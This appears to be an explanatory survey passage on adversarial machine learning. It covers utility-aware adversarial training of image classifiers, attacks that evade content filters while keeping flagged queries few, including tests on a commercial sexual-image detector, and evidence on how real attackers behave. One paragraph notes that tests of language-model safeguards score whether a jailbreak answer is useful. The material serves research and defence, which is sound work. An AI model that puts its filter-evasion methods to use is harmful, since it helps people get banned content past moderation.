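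In the spam test described earlier, this made the filter less sensitive to a wrong guess about the spammer's beliefs. The bank still has to choose the distributions from which it draws the fraudsters' utilities and beliefs. If no simulated fraudster would split a payment, the classifier does not account for that attack.

### Training against assumed incentives

Ehrenberg and colleagues apply the idea to image classifiers. In ordinary adversarial training, the simulated attacker accepts any wrong label. They give the attacker a utility u(y, y′) for turning an input of class y into the label y′, usually 1 for labels the attacker wants and 0 for all others. The attack is

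δ_u = the change δ within the budget that maximises u(y, f(x + δ))

where f(x) is the classifier's label. The defender chooses a set U of plausible utilities and trains the classifier to

minimise, over classifiers f, the highest average loss on x + δ_u for any u in U

A classifier can be trained against the worst attacker whose utility is in a set U. If U contains every possible utility, this is ordinary adversarial training, because the worst attacker is satisfied with any error. It is training without attacks if the only attacker in U wants nothing. With a smaller U, the classifier has fewer errors to guard against.

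The potential benefit is large. On CIFAR-10, one adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 79.8% on unaltered images, compared with 93.1% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 45.5% against an attacker who accepted any wrong label. Against attackers who wanted one particular wrong label for each class, it averaged 69.9%, ranging from 59.8% to 77.3% depending on the labels.

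Ehrenberg and colleagues then trained networks against two kinds of attacker. One wants the network to mistake an image for something in the same category, such as a dog for a cat, perhaps because such errors attract less attention. The other wants it to mistake an image for something in a different category, such as a dog for a truck. For road signs, the categories were round and triangular. The table gives accuracy in per cent for one type of network, with ordinary adversarial training and with training against the assumed attacker.

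| Images | Labels the attacker wants | No attack | Assumed attacker | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Same category | 79.8 → 78.9 | 49.6 → 52.5 | 45.5 → 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Different category | 79.8 → 85.1 | 67.4 → 73.4 | 45.5 → 33.4 |
| Road signs | Same category | 90.9 → 92.0 | 55.4 → 64.9 | 53.9 → 61.7 |
| Road signs | Different category | 90.9 → 92.0 | 73.0 → 79.1 | 53.9 → 49.0 |

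The improvement for road signs in the same category is probably overstated, because the two training methods used different batch sizes (the number of images the network processes before each adjustment). With equal batch sizes, the new method reached 57.0% against the assumed attacker, only 1.6 points above ordinary adversarial training. For different categories, it still led by 5.4 points.

The largest gains generally came against attackers who want labels that are hard to reach. Ordinary attacks tend to make a classifier mistake one animal for another, and much of adversarial training goes toward resisting these errors. That training is wasted if the attacker only wants animals to be classified as vehicles.

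A wrong assumption about the attacker's goal can lower accuracy more than a right one raises it. In another experiment on CIFAR-10, training against attackers who want a different category raised accuracy against them from 56.8% to 69.8%. But when the attacker wanted the same category, accuracy was 23.8%, compared with 46.4% for ordinary adversarial training. If these are the only two possible attackers, the assumption has to be right about 64% of the time for the gains to offset the losses. This calculation leaves out unaltered images, on which the new method was 12.6 points more accurate. That benefit is considerable if attacks are rare.

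The defender can hedge by training against a mix of the assumed attacker and randomly chosen ones. In tests with attackers who wanted each class to receive one particular label, the method kept some advantage when the assumption was right, even if 80% of the training used random attackers. When the assumption was wrong, a larger share of random attackers helped, but against the worst possible attacker the network always did worse than one with ordinary adversarial training.

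Defenders can infer what attackers want from past attacks. When simulated attackers with one target label per class attacked an ordinary network, Ehrenberg and colleagues recovered all their preferences from the labels the network gave. Against an adversarially trained network, the labels identified the target of only 54% of attacks, because many attacks failed or produced a different wrong label. Comparing the altered images with simulated attacks on each class identified every target, but this requires the original images, so a site that receives only the altered images can't do it.

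Neither changes within the budget nor failure reduces the attacker's utility in these experiments. But failure may be the largest loss for an attacker who has to send queries to a content filter.

### The cost of a flagged query

Lowd and Meek's spammer could send thousands of test messages for free. Researchers later designed attacks that needed fewer queries, but they usually counted every query equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong cost for an attacker who faces a filter for banned content. Uploading a harmless photo attracts no attention, while uploading one that the filter flags can get the account suspended. Their attacker minimises

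cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter flags, c₀ is the small cost of any query, and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one.

In the attacks studied, the attacker sees only the filter's label. The attacker chooses a direction in which to change the image, measures the distance to the decision boundary in that direction, and adjusts the direction to shorten the distance. Most of the attacks measure the distance by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the boundary, and the filter flags about half of these queries.

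An attacker who wants few flags can start from an image that passes the filter and move towards the original in small steps until the filter flags one. With 1,000 possible positions, this takes up to 1,000 queries but only one flag. Binary search takes about ten queries, of which about five are flagged. A search with large steps followed by small ones takes about 60 queries and two flags. The paper's title refers to a well-known puzzle with the same trade-off, in which the aim is to find the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking.

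The table gives the median number of queries needed to bring altered ImageNet photos within a Euclidean distance of 10 of the originals. The totals for the redesigned attacks are derived from the increases Debenedetti and colleagues report.

| Attack | Flagged queries | All queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 4,975 | 9,731 |
| Boundary Attack | 3,843 | 4,555 |
| Sign-OPT | 1,528 | 2,873 |
| HopSkipJump | 953 | 1,752 |
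| OPT, redesigned | 686 | about 1.7 million |
| HopSkipJump, redesigned | about 610 | about 1.1 million |

Counting only flagged queries doesn't change the ranking of the four original attacks, but redesigning them to reduce flagged queries does. The redesigned version of OPT, one of the oldest and least efficient attacks, needs fewer flagged queries than the newer attacks in their original form. OPT uses nearly all its queries to measure distances, which an attacker can do with few flags. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump save queries by checking only whether a given change crosses the boundary, and about half of those checks produce a flag.

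By the table's figures, redesigning HopSkipJump is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an unflagged one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that it costs between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much. Facebook, for example, allowed 1,000 photos in an album but restricted an account for a day after seven violations. Because the estimated range includes 3,300, the redesigned attack might or might not cost less than the original. The researchers also doubt that attackers could realistically use any of these attacks against a deployed system.

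The result is clearer for RayS, an attack that limits the largest change to any pixel value. Debenedetti and colleagues tested it on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original attack needed 225 queries per image, 172 of them flagged, while the redesigned one needed 311, 79 of them flagged. The original is better by total queries, but if an attacker abandons each account after seven flags, it uses up 25 accounts per image, compared with 12 for the redesigned version.

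Those attacks found changes that were noticeable but left the content of the images recognisable. That may be enough for someone who posts banned pictures, and a smaller change would take more queries. The attacker could avoid flags during the search by building the image against a surrogate model, although such images often fail against the real filter. When failure has serious consequences, as with rejected Android apps, the attacker has a reason to add a safety margin before the first upload.

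### Realistic goals and real attackers

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most papers on defences had studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security problem. They wanted researchers to state an attacker's goals and abilities, instead of assuming that every attacker starts from a given image and may change it only slightly. Someone who uploads a banned picture, for example, can choose which picture to use and can also crop it or add a border.

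Some tests of the safeguards on language models now score whether the answer would be useful to the person asking, as well as whether the model refused. If only refusal is scored, a vague or wrong answer counts as a successful attack, even though the attacker gains little or nothing from it, much like a spammer whose message reaches the inbox without its advert.

Evidence about real attackers is thin. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) came from a collaboration between industry and academia. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the collaboration could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft an attack in the real world. The cropping, masking and blurring found on phishing pages don't require gradients.

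*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the finding to systems that detect network intrusions. An outsider normally can't see such a system's gradients or send it test queries, and many of its features depend on one another, so the attacker can't change them freely. The paper considers it more practical for attackers to make simple changes without any knowledge of the model. It cites the 2022 study for this and offers no new observations of attackers. From this point, it argues that most defences against gradient attacks achieve too little to justify their drawbacks.

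The failure to find such attackers is also weaker evidence of their absence than it seems, because defenders mostly study the attacks they notice. A file or payment that passes with a large margin may never be reviewed. Even when defenders have an altered file, they may not be able to tell how the attacker found the changes.

An attacker who doesn't compute gradients can still have the utility that researchers assume. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker might use fuzzing, which means trying many random variations. It models this attacker by modifying its own gradient-based attack to pick candidate changes at random. The attacker still keeps whichever candidate scores best, so the goal is the same but the search is less efficient.
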